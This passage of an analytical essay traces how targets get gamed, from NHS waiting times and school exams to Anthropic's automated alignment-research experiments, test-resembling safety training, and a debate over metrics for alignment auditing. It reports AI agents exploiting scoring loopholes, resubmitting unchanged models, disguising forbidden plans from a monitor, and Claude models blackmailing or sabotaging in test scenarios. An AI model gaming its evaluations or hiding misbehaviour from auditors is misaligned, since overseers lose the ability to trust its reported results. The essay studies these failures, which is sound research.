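| Patients spend no more than 4 hours in the emergency department | Kept patients in ambulances outside; cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while performance was being measured |
| Emergency patients get a hospital bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
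| Maximum waits for first appointments and operations | Deliberately misreported their lists (3 of 41 trusts in a spot check) |
| Maximum wait for a first eye appointment | One hospital cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

The eye patients are the most serious case. The hospital harmed them without falsifying anything, by moving effort from appointments that did not count toward the target to appointments that did, as the multitask model predicts. Bringing in extra staff, by contrast, gave the patients who came that week faster care, and it belongs in the catalogue only because the improvement was temporary.

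### Did emergency departments cheat?

The studies disagree most about the four-hour target. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) examined all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the neglect of unmeasured care or the misleadingly good results that critics had predicted. But according to Bevan and Hood, official figures for 2004/05 put 96% of patients within the four hours, while only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misremember, or count from an earlier moment than the hospital does, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by memory alone.

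*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) suggests that much of the improvement was real. In records from 2011 to 2013, a very large number of patients left the emergency department just before four hours. The researchers estimated the pattern without the target and concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted people mainly to meet the target, which raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

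The estimate of deaths depends on the assumption that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise similar to those they didn't hurry. The researchers found no difference in the characteristics they could observe. If staff had only written down false departure times, patients wouldn't have been treated faster, and it would be hard to explain why fewer died.

A cluster of patients at the limit is therefore weak evidence of cheating. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) uses a better test. The target was for 95% of patients to leave within six hours. Stays of 360 to 369 minutes should be spread about evenly across the ten values, so about 10% of them should last exactly 360 minutes. At one hospital the figure reached 24%, which suggests that staff were rounding times down to the limit. All four hospitals in the study gamed the target,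 and did so more after they had made the real improvements. New Zealand applied only informal pressure, but nobody independently checked the times.

Researchers reached different verdicts on the English targets partly because they asked different questions and looked at different outcomes. An average over 155 trusts can improve greatly while a minority falsify their records, and a catalogue of bad cases can't show what happened on average. Death rates also miss harms such as a patient going blind because of a cancelled appointment. The targets almost certainly shortened waits, though in emergency departments probably by less than the official figures suggested. They also harmed some patients whose care no target covered.

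### Campbell's remedies and Ridgway's doubt

Like Bevan and Hood, who did not want to abolish targets, Campbell did not want to abolish indicators. He proposed studying how people discover that an indicator has been corrupted, then building those methods into institutions. An outside evaluator had exposed the coaching in Texarkana, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog. A union is unlikely to be neutral about private contractors who teach children, but a watchdog that hopes to find fault may look harder. Campbell also wanted researchers to study indicators that seem to resist distortion, such as the cost-of-living index.

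Bevan and Hood add random checks, an independent body to audit performance data, and inspectors who visit in person, since staff often tip them off about problems. They compare random checks to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

Campbell's third remedy was to use several indicators, all known to be imperfect, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway doubted this would work. Ridgway, writing about management in 1956, pointed out that people who must satisfy several measures still have to decide how to divide their effort. Combining the measures into one score settles that question but creates a new single target.

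The NHS later did this when it condensed about 50 kinds of targets into a rating of zero to three stars for each trust. A trust with three stars could still contain a terrible clinical service, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care. Several indicators are more useful when people compare them than when they combine them. The gap between the official four-hour figures and the patient survey was informative because nobody had averaged the two. The King's Fund, a health charity, makes a similar point with four imaginary emergency departments that have very different problems but the same average wait of 173 minutes.

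Campbell wanted researchers to evaluate programmes and refuse to evaluate the people who ran them. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that "cowardice" was also a motive, because administrators can sabotage an evaluation that threatens their careers. He advised people who propose a programme to stress how serious the problem is, not how certain they are of the solution, so that they can try something else if the programme fails. Critics replied that a leader who admits doubts will get a half-hearted effort from everyone else.

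The English government broke this last rule by threatening hospital managers personally, and waiting times fell. Propper and colleagues followed the rule in their study, which evaluated the policy rather than any particular hospital, so no manager gained or lost from their estimates.

### One number for two jobs

Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, who study how armies assess their own performance, distinguish between measures that inform commanders and measures that motivate subordinates. A commander deciding whether a strategy is working needs a figure that reflects everything affecting the war, reported by people who gain nothing by distorting it. To motivate a battalion, the figure should depend mainly on what that battalion does, and the result must have consequences.

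In Vietnam, Westmoreland could have judged whether attrition was working from the size of the enemy's forces, but no battalion could do much to change that size. A battalion could raise its own body count, so the count could motivate officers. But once their careers depended on the count, officers had a reason to inflate it, and it became less useful for judging the strategy. Removing the career consequences would have made honest reports more likely but given officers less reason to pursue the enemy.

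The same conflict arises when the people being monitored are criminals. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An analysis of old records showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known about the monitoring and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

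Promising staff that a figure is "for information only" may not prevent distortion. Ridgway warned that staff take whatever their managers measure to define what matters in the job. It is safer to have different people collect the figure that sets rewards and the figure that informs decisions. For example, a lab could reward its teams for results on one benchmark, but decide whether to continue the whole line of research using tests that those teams neither see nor run.

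### Hiding audit questions in the exam

Schools have a way to get both kinds of information from one exam. A separate audit test such as NAEP includes too few pupils from each school to do this. In 2010 Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring tests, which place audit questions inside the rewarded exam itself:

1. Test designers study past exams to find what teachers could predict, such as a skill that always appears in the same kind of question.
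2. They write audit questions on the same skills without the predictable features.
3. They mix these with the ordinary questions, so that pupils try equally hard on both.
4. They compare how results on the two kinds of question change over time or differ between schools.

Suppose pupils at one school answer 70% of ordinary questions and 60% of audit questions correctly. Four years later the figures are 82% and 64%. The original 10-point gap may only mean that the audit questions are harder. But the gap has since grown by 8 points, so 8 of the 12 points gained on ordinary questions did not carry over to the audit questions.

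Koretz and colleagues tried the method in three pilot studies with New York State's maths exams in 2011 and 2012, and found signs of score inflation. A first trial has no earlier audit results for comparison, so it is less useful for measuring how much inflation has built up than for showing where it is worse.

The main drawback is that audit questions take up space in the exam. If 100 pupils each answer five of them, the typical error in the change between two years is at least 3 percentage points, so the school in the example could detect its 8-point problem but not a 2-point one. More audit questions would make the estimate more precise, but the exam would have to be longer or include fewer ordinary questions. Designers also have to keep replacing the audit questions, because teachers can learn to predict those too. Held-out tests for AI researchers use the same principle and have the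 same weakness if people reuse them.

### When a target does more good than harm

A target is worth having when the real improvement it produces is worth more than the damage and the cost of checking. As a formula,

net benefit = *v* × (1 − *g*) × *R* − *L* − *C*

where *R* is the reported improvement, *g* is the share of it that is false, *v* is the value of each real point, *L* is the value lost in neglected work and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a hospital reports an improvement of 100 points, each worth 1 if real. If 20% of it is false, the neglected work costs 30 and checking costs 10, the target does 40 points of good. If half of it is false and the neglected work costs 50, the target does 10 points of harm.

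Genuine improvement on a measure is most valuable when the measure covers most of the goal. This is probably the main reason hospital targets did better than many exam targets. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so a hospital that truly shortens them has achieved part of the goal. An exam score only samples what pupils should know. Most alignment benchmarks are closer to exams, since a high honesty score is not valuable in itself.

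The share of reports that are false depends on whether managers gain by falsifying them. Suppose a manager gains 10 points from a false report and loses 100 if caught. A 5% chance of being caught is too small to deter anyone, because the expected penalty is only 5 points. Auditing one report in five raises the expected penalty to 20, provided the auditors can recognise a false report. The government therefore doesn't need to check every report, but managers must not know which ones it will check.

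Neglected work does less harm when there is little of it and somebody notices the damage early. The hospital with the eye clinic could have set a limit for follow-up appointments as well, but a target for every kind of appointment would soon have produced another set of 50. Watching for harm is often more practical. If neglect causes a loss of 2 points a month, the total loss is 2 points when staff notice after one month and 48 when they notice after two years, which is more than the whole net benefit in the first example.

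People also need an honest way to reach the target. Propper and colleagues suggest that the English policy worked partly because the government provided extra money and announced the limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* also links the shorter waits of the 2000s to an increase in supply. Because the government had set each year's stricter limit in advance, a hospital did not make its own next target harder by doing better than required. Soviet planners, by contrast, based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director avoided beating the plan by much.

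Targets are much less effective when a service lacks the capacity to meet them. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reported that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets, and recommended setting only a few, based on how much care the service could provide.

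## Automated alignment research scored by benchmarks

The two experiments with automated alignment researchers, both published in 2026 through Anthropic's fellows programme, included a second measure from the start, whereas researchers studying schools and hospitals usually had to find one after the target was in place. The experimenters withheld some tests from the agents and recorded what the agents tried.

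### Training a strong model from a weak one

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one. Researchers use this as a proxy for a problem they expect to face later, with the weak model standing in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

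Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to the nine copies of Claude that Anthropic described in April. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%. If the strong model reaches 65% after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a score of 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that it did as well with the teacher's labels as with correct ones, although it would still be wrong 20% of the time.

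Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. With the invented accuracies above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at 0.23 and 79.4% of the time at 0.97.

Some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting the test. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw a score each time, so the test questions guided their search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at judging code.

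A method that had scored 0.78 on the small models failed to transfer to a production model. When the researchers adapted it to train Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of reading the model's own preferences was too crude, and one failed attempt with one method is weak evidence. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

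The agents also found ways to raise the score that were unrelated to the research problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries. On the maths and coding tasks, some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training questions, because both sets contained the same accidental patterns. A false gain can therefore also appear on a held-out test built from similar material. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

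### Nine agents with the same few ideas

The researchers gave the nine agents vague starting points, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. When the researchers ran nine agents without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

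To measure this, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the mix's Shannon entropy, which measures variety in bits. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If five work on one family and four on another, it is about 1 bit. The researchers call such a fall "entropy collapse", and it happened quickly when agents were not assigned directions.

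Human scientists also crowd onto the same projects, but often because exploring is risky for their careers. The agents had no careers to protect, and probably converged because copies of the same model, given the same problem, tend to have the same first ideas. A lab that uses nine copies of one model therefore has to supply the variety that nine people with different training would bring. Here, giving each agent a vague suggestion was enough.

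In smaller tests during development, agents did worse when given more detailed instructions. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps went straight from a plan to a full experiment, while agents that planned their own work first ran a small test to see whether the idea made sense. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded principled turned out to be useless. These tests were informal, but their results fit Scott's observation that work suffers when people follow the rules exactly.

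In the collapse, the agents narrowed the range of answers they tried. This was not research drift, because they all worked on the same scored question throughout.

### Ten failures, each with several benchmarks

For the second, broader experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model reads). The five agents working on each failure shared a leaderboard and could copy and extend the code for any method on it.

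Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three shares. The scores in this example are invented.

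| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The product of the shares is 0.10 and its cube root is 0.46. If the model had not improved on benchmark C, the overall score would have been zero, while an ordinary average would still have been 0.43, so the agents could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another. This scoring method addresses part of Ridgway's worry about combining several measures into one, but it protects only what someone chose to include in the benchmarks.

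A separate check of general ability disqualified a method if the trained model had become clearly worse at answering knowledge questions, solving school maths problems or following instructions.

By Anthropic's account, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

### Were the agents better than human researchers?

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

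Unlike the agents, the people could not test their ideas and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Someone who had seen that result might have fixed their idea within an hour. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

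Comparing averages makes the difference look even larger. On deception, the agents closed about 85% of the gap across several runs, while the six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. That proposal and the agents' method also used the same idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as in neutral conditions.

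In a second test, Chen and colleagues examined whether people could help by choosing where the agents started. They began 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found similar results. They also gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas. The search was more varied at first, but it lost the extra variety within about 20 methods and its final score was no higher.

This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. The instructions may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told the agents to drop a human idea once another method clearly beat it, and a leaderboard showed the agents which method was winning. The agents had also all read the same survey of published methods.

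### How narrow the search became

Chen and colleagues classified all 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used one published approach, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this concentration to the dominant literature on each failure.

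On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents did switch to a different kind of training about halfway through, because it scored better. Across the ten failures, the variety of approaches had no clear relationship with the score. If one approach is the best, a team that uses it 98% of the time has wasted little effort.

In a small experiment, the researchers repeated two runs with an extra rule that agents could try a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. On power seeking, the resulting method matched the original run's method on the leaderboard but did much better in a separate audit. On sycophancy, the new method scored higher on the leaderboard but did worse in the audit. In both cases the leaderboard was a poor guide to which method was safer, though with one run each this could be chance.

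The leaderboard may have encouraged the agents to converge, but it also seems to have helped them. When the researchers removed the leaderboard and the forum in a sycophancy run, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by more than 6 percentage points.

### What happened with only one benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the same report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a team that had a single benchmark to raise. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that test for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

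The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. They then ran each team's winning method on tests it had not been developed for. The average change was close to zero, so nearly all of the gain was what is called score inflation in school testing.

This is the closest match to the school results in either experiment, and it did not require cheating. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains made the model refuse far more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected those methods. But the gains from the methods that passed did not transfer either. A lab that adopted one good jailbreak benchmark and rewarded progress on it could have recorded large gains without making its model any safer.

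### Losses within the permitted margin

The agents' best method for each of the ten failures also left the model worse at following instructions. For five of the failures, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. All ten methods still passed the instruction-following check, because it used only 200 prompts and could not reliably distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from random error.

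Any one of these falls could be noise, but all ten together are hard to explain by chance. If training had no effect and a fall were as likely as a rise, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The true probability is higher because the ten runs used the same prompts and some shared a starting model. Still, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that nothing changed.

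Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor would have behaved in much the same way. The agents gained nothing from protecting instruction-following beyond the limit, and any method that traded some of it for a better safety score would have moved up the leaderboard. The agents still included something meant to preserve the model's general abilities in 63% of the methods.

Two longer runs show how closely such a search can approach a limit. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two much larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model refuse more harmless requests, and in both runs the winning method only just passed this test. In one run, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and a rejected one scored 48.0. The gap arose mostly because agents could find bigger safety gains only by making the model refuse more. The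 limit worked here, but where a limit is loose, a long enough search is likely to exploit whatever it allows.

### Gains that survived other tests

Most of the methods developed on several benchmarks did work elsewhere. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. They also audited these methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the second model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure.

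Beating an untrained model is a weak test, however. The school audits measured how much of the gain carried over, and here that depends on a method's position on the leaderboard. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
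| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking produced almost all of the improvement. On prompt injection it accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points, and on deception the top method was no better than the middle one. The later part of the search may therefore have raised the benchmark scores without making the models much safer. Chen and colleagues leave this question open, because four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether gains have stopped or only slowed.

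If the pattern is real, a lab could audit methods during the search and stop when the audit results no longer improve, instead of waiting for the benchmark score to level off.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Most of the others broke the rules on training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported. The true number could be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they intended. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

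The result closest to real use is also the hardest to check. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of a somewhat stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score in this run, so Petri was no longer an independent audit. The result also covers only the ten failures, whereas the full training had to deal with many others.

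### Mini-papers

Five agents working for two days produce more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore required each method to have a "mini-paper" before training began, explaining the motivation, citing at least five related works, and describing the training objective, data and settings. A monitoring model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed significantly. The system then froze the text so that an agent could not change its stated reasons after seeing the result.

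The mini-papers made the agents' work legible in Scott's sense. Without them, it would have been hard to discover that 98% of the sycophancy methods shared one approach. They also guard against inventing a justification after the result is known, a common fault in human research.

The requirement might also have changed the work, because an agent that must cite five related papers may find it easier to propose a variation on a published method than something with no precedent. Both would help explain why the agents stayed so close to the literature, but the survey they read at the start is at least as likely a cause. The researchers would need runs without mini-papers to separate the effect of the requirement from that of the survey, and they do not report any.

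### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has also described a case in which its own staff improved a test score without much improving the model's behavior outside the test. Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried generating thousands of similar situations and training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation.

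The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

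The researchers then tried training examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. These examples worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better on a broader audit. But the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, so being unlike the test was not enough by itself.

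If Anthropic had tracked only the original test, the two kinds of training would have looked equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models it trained on cases resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. By its own account, Anthropic noticed that a good score was misleading and changed its methods, which a lab subject to Campbell's law would have found difficult.

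### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

In all these experiments, the agents or the staff learned from a score which ideas had worked. Someone choosing between research projects has to judge them before there are any results. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether models can make this judgment about AI safety projects.

Baig and colleagues used the researchers' ratings to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and the raters had been confident. A model had to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have done so 77% of the time. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders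 on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But models that were among the best at other tasks clearly did not always do well on this one.

The comparison somewhat favours the human researchers, because they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the projects to see who was right. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore score badly wherever it disagreed with them, but this seems unlikely to explain scores near 50%, which a model would get by guessing.

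Anthropic suggests that agents might not need good judgement if they can easily try enough ideas. The nine agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But this approach works only with a way to distinguish successes from failures, and both experiments used the score for that.

### People had already chosen the problems

The researchers chose problems that suited the agents before any agent began work. Wen and colleagues wanted a problem with an objective measure, partly because they hoped that handing over such work would free people for vaguer questions. Chen and colleagues considered only failures that others had already studied widely. They then paired each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve, and excluded any benchmark that had fewer than 25 usable test items or on which the model already scored above 0.9. They point out that agents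 have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

These were sensible choices for an experiment, but they limit what the results can show. The agents worked on a problem that already had several good measures. They made real progress, used a narrow range of methods, and did worse where the checks were less strict. No agent or manager in these experiments had to divide computing power between a problem with a score and one without. A test of research drift would have to repeatedly require that choice and track how much computing power went to the unscored problem.

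## Should alignment research have numerical measures of progress?

Some alignment researchers want numerical measures of progress on more of their problems. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025), who works at Anthropic, argues for such measures in alignment auditing, which means examining an AI system for hidden goals or bad habits, such as flattering its users. Marks compares auditing unfavourably with fields whose researchers know exactly what they are trying to improve. People who design model architectures, for example, try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Marks admits that perplexity is imperfect, but says that in practice researchers aren't looking for tricks to lower it without building better models.

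### Scoring the tools that auditors use

Marks's proposed measure comes from the auditing game, which works as follows:

1. Researchers train a model to have a fault they have chosen.
2. An AI agent that doesn't know the fault investigates the model.
3. The researchers repeat the investigation many times and record how often the agent finds the fault.
4. They give the agent a new tool and see how much its success rate rises.

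If an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs without a tool and 45 with it, the tool scores 15 percentage points. Marks thinks scoring tools this way would give researchers a clearer aim. Someone who builds tools for comparing two models might now check whether the reported differences look right. Marks would instead have them test whether the tool helps an agent discover that a model trained on insecure computer code has become misaligned in other ways.

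According to Marks, alignment research pays four costs for having no such measure:

- The field grows slowly, because newcomers can't tell what to work on.
- Nobody knows which lines of research are paying off, so people argue about it.
- Researchers defer to a few prominent colleagues, who have limited time and may be wrong.
- A research team gets little feedback on a project until it publishes the results and sees how others receive them.

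The low initial agreement between researchers in the TASTE study supports the second complaint.

Marks also says the measure was far from ready. In August 2025 there was only one good test model for open-ended audits. It had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, though Marks thought a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. The team therefore had to develop and test the auditing agent on the same model. The model had also learned its fault partly from documents that more or less described the fault, so an auditor who found one of these documents had most of the answer.

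An advantage of planted faults is that researchers can tell which ones an auditor missed. With an ordinary model, they can check whether a reported fault is real, but they don't know how many others remain. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* warns in its appendix that researchers could end up with tools that work only on artificial test models. It suggests also using faults that arose by accident, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Marks therefore claims only that the success rate has "the right shape" for a measure of progress.

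### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because great advances change scientists' concepts and nobody can score the new theory on the old theory's scale. He added that alignment is a serious problem because machine learning researchers pursue scores and don't try to explain how their systems think. Making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning, he argued, would lead people away from the explanations it ought to supply.

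Marks answered that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can. The atomic physicists of 1945 did this by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks also argued that Ngo's objection applies to any concrete problem chosen in advance, whether or not it has a numerical measure.

In a longer reply, Ngo largely accepted this. Ngo wrote that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve, and that predicting what the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as inventing it. Ngo also argued that the four drawbacks Marks described are signs of a healthy young science. In Ngo's view, newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing. They should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and a proxy designed by someone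 else will distract them from that. Ngo suspected that the disagreement stemmed from a belief that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

Marks agreed with that belief but denied having called for metrics in general. The post proposed one particular measure, which Marks had arrived at after long work on auditing, and Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. Marks also conceded that the four drawbacks may be normal in a young field, but would still welcome an advance that made it easier to see which research was producing results. The exchange ended there, so they never debated whether an auditing agent's success rate is a good measure.

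Ngo's argument is strongest for research that aims at new concepts, since any score chosen today would use today's concepts. It is weaker as advice on running a lab. Ngo says great researchers can judge the quality of their own work, and is happy for junior researchers to disagree and pursue different ideas. But somebody still has to divide the computing power among them, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them have good judgement.

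Another commenter thought Ngo had the wrong goal, because alignment research is an engineering project that needs some science along the way. Most sciences can do without consensus because other people can easily check a prediction. Where checking is hard, people rely on reputation, so a trustworthy measure would make the field less dependent on its leading figures. This supports measuring only if the measure makes results easier to check.

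### How good are the test models?

Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, thought building good test models was the hard and valuable part, and Marks agreed. Roger also expected a tool to succeed almost always or almost never on a particular test model. If so, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a fault that no earlier tool could reveal.

An average could hide this difference. Suppose an agent finds the fault half the time in nine test models and never in a tenth. A tool that raises its success rate to 60% on each of the nine lifts the average by 9 points. A tool that makes it succeed every time on the tenth, and does nothing for the others, lifts the average by 10. The tools look almost equally good, but the lab could have matched the first by running the agent again, since two independent attempts at 50% succeed at least once 75% of the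 time. No number of attempts would have found the tenth fault. (This assumes that the lab can recognise a correct answer when it sees one. Marks says that confirming a suspicion is usually much easier than forming it.)

Marks took the continuous score more seriously than Roger did, and defended using agents because a researcher can run fresh copies of them many times during a project to see whether a tool is improving. Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

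Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, found the proposal reasonable but worried that test models would differ too much from the most worrying systems. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so an auditor can often expose them just by provoking them in various ways. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the most worrying systems. A score on current test models might therefore reward tools that depend on the model hiding its aims badly.

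One commenter said that even an audit that found every planted fault would be weak evidence that a new model was safe. A capable model working against its auditors would deliberately exploit whatever their tools couldn't detect, and finding planted faults doesn't test for that.

In later experiments with automated alignment researchers, gains on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests, while gains on several benchmarks together usually did. This supports Marks's insistence on a varied set of test models, and suggests that a lab with only one test model should not use it to rank its tools. But the models in those experiments weren't hiding anything skilfully, so the results don't address Greenblatt's argument.

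### Could solving a visible problem do harm?

A good measure could also have bad effects outside the research itself. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that real progress on some problems may leave people less safe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, uses "legible" more loosely than Scott, for problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand. The argument has four premises:

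1. Leaders can see some safety problems but not others.
2. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they can see appears unsolved, but may well deploy it while a hidden problem remains.
3. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones.
4. Researchers and funders tend to overlook the same problems as leaders do, so few people are working on them.

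Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which researchers solve a visible problem in year 5 and a hidden one in year 8. The last column changes the second premise by having leaders deploy the system in year 4 regardless of what they can see.

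| What researchers do | Leaders wait until they see no unsolved problem | Leaders deploy in year 4 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Deployment in year 5, hidden problem unsolved | Both problems unsolved |
| Speed up work on the visible problem and solve it in year 3 | Deployment in year 3, hidden problem unsolved | Only the hidden problem unsolved |
| Make the hidden problem visible | Deployment in year 8, both problems solved | Both problems unsolved |

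Work on the visible problem does harm in the middle column and good in the last, so the conclusion depends heavily on how leaders behave. Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

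Dai replied that the argument still works if it covers only problems that are likely to delay deployment. Dai's examples include models that help terrorists build biological weapons. This narrower argument may leave out much alignment research, because many of the problems studied may not delay deployment. One commenter doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because of flaws in its model spec, the document that sets out how the model should behave. If so, improving the document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward.

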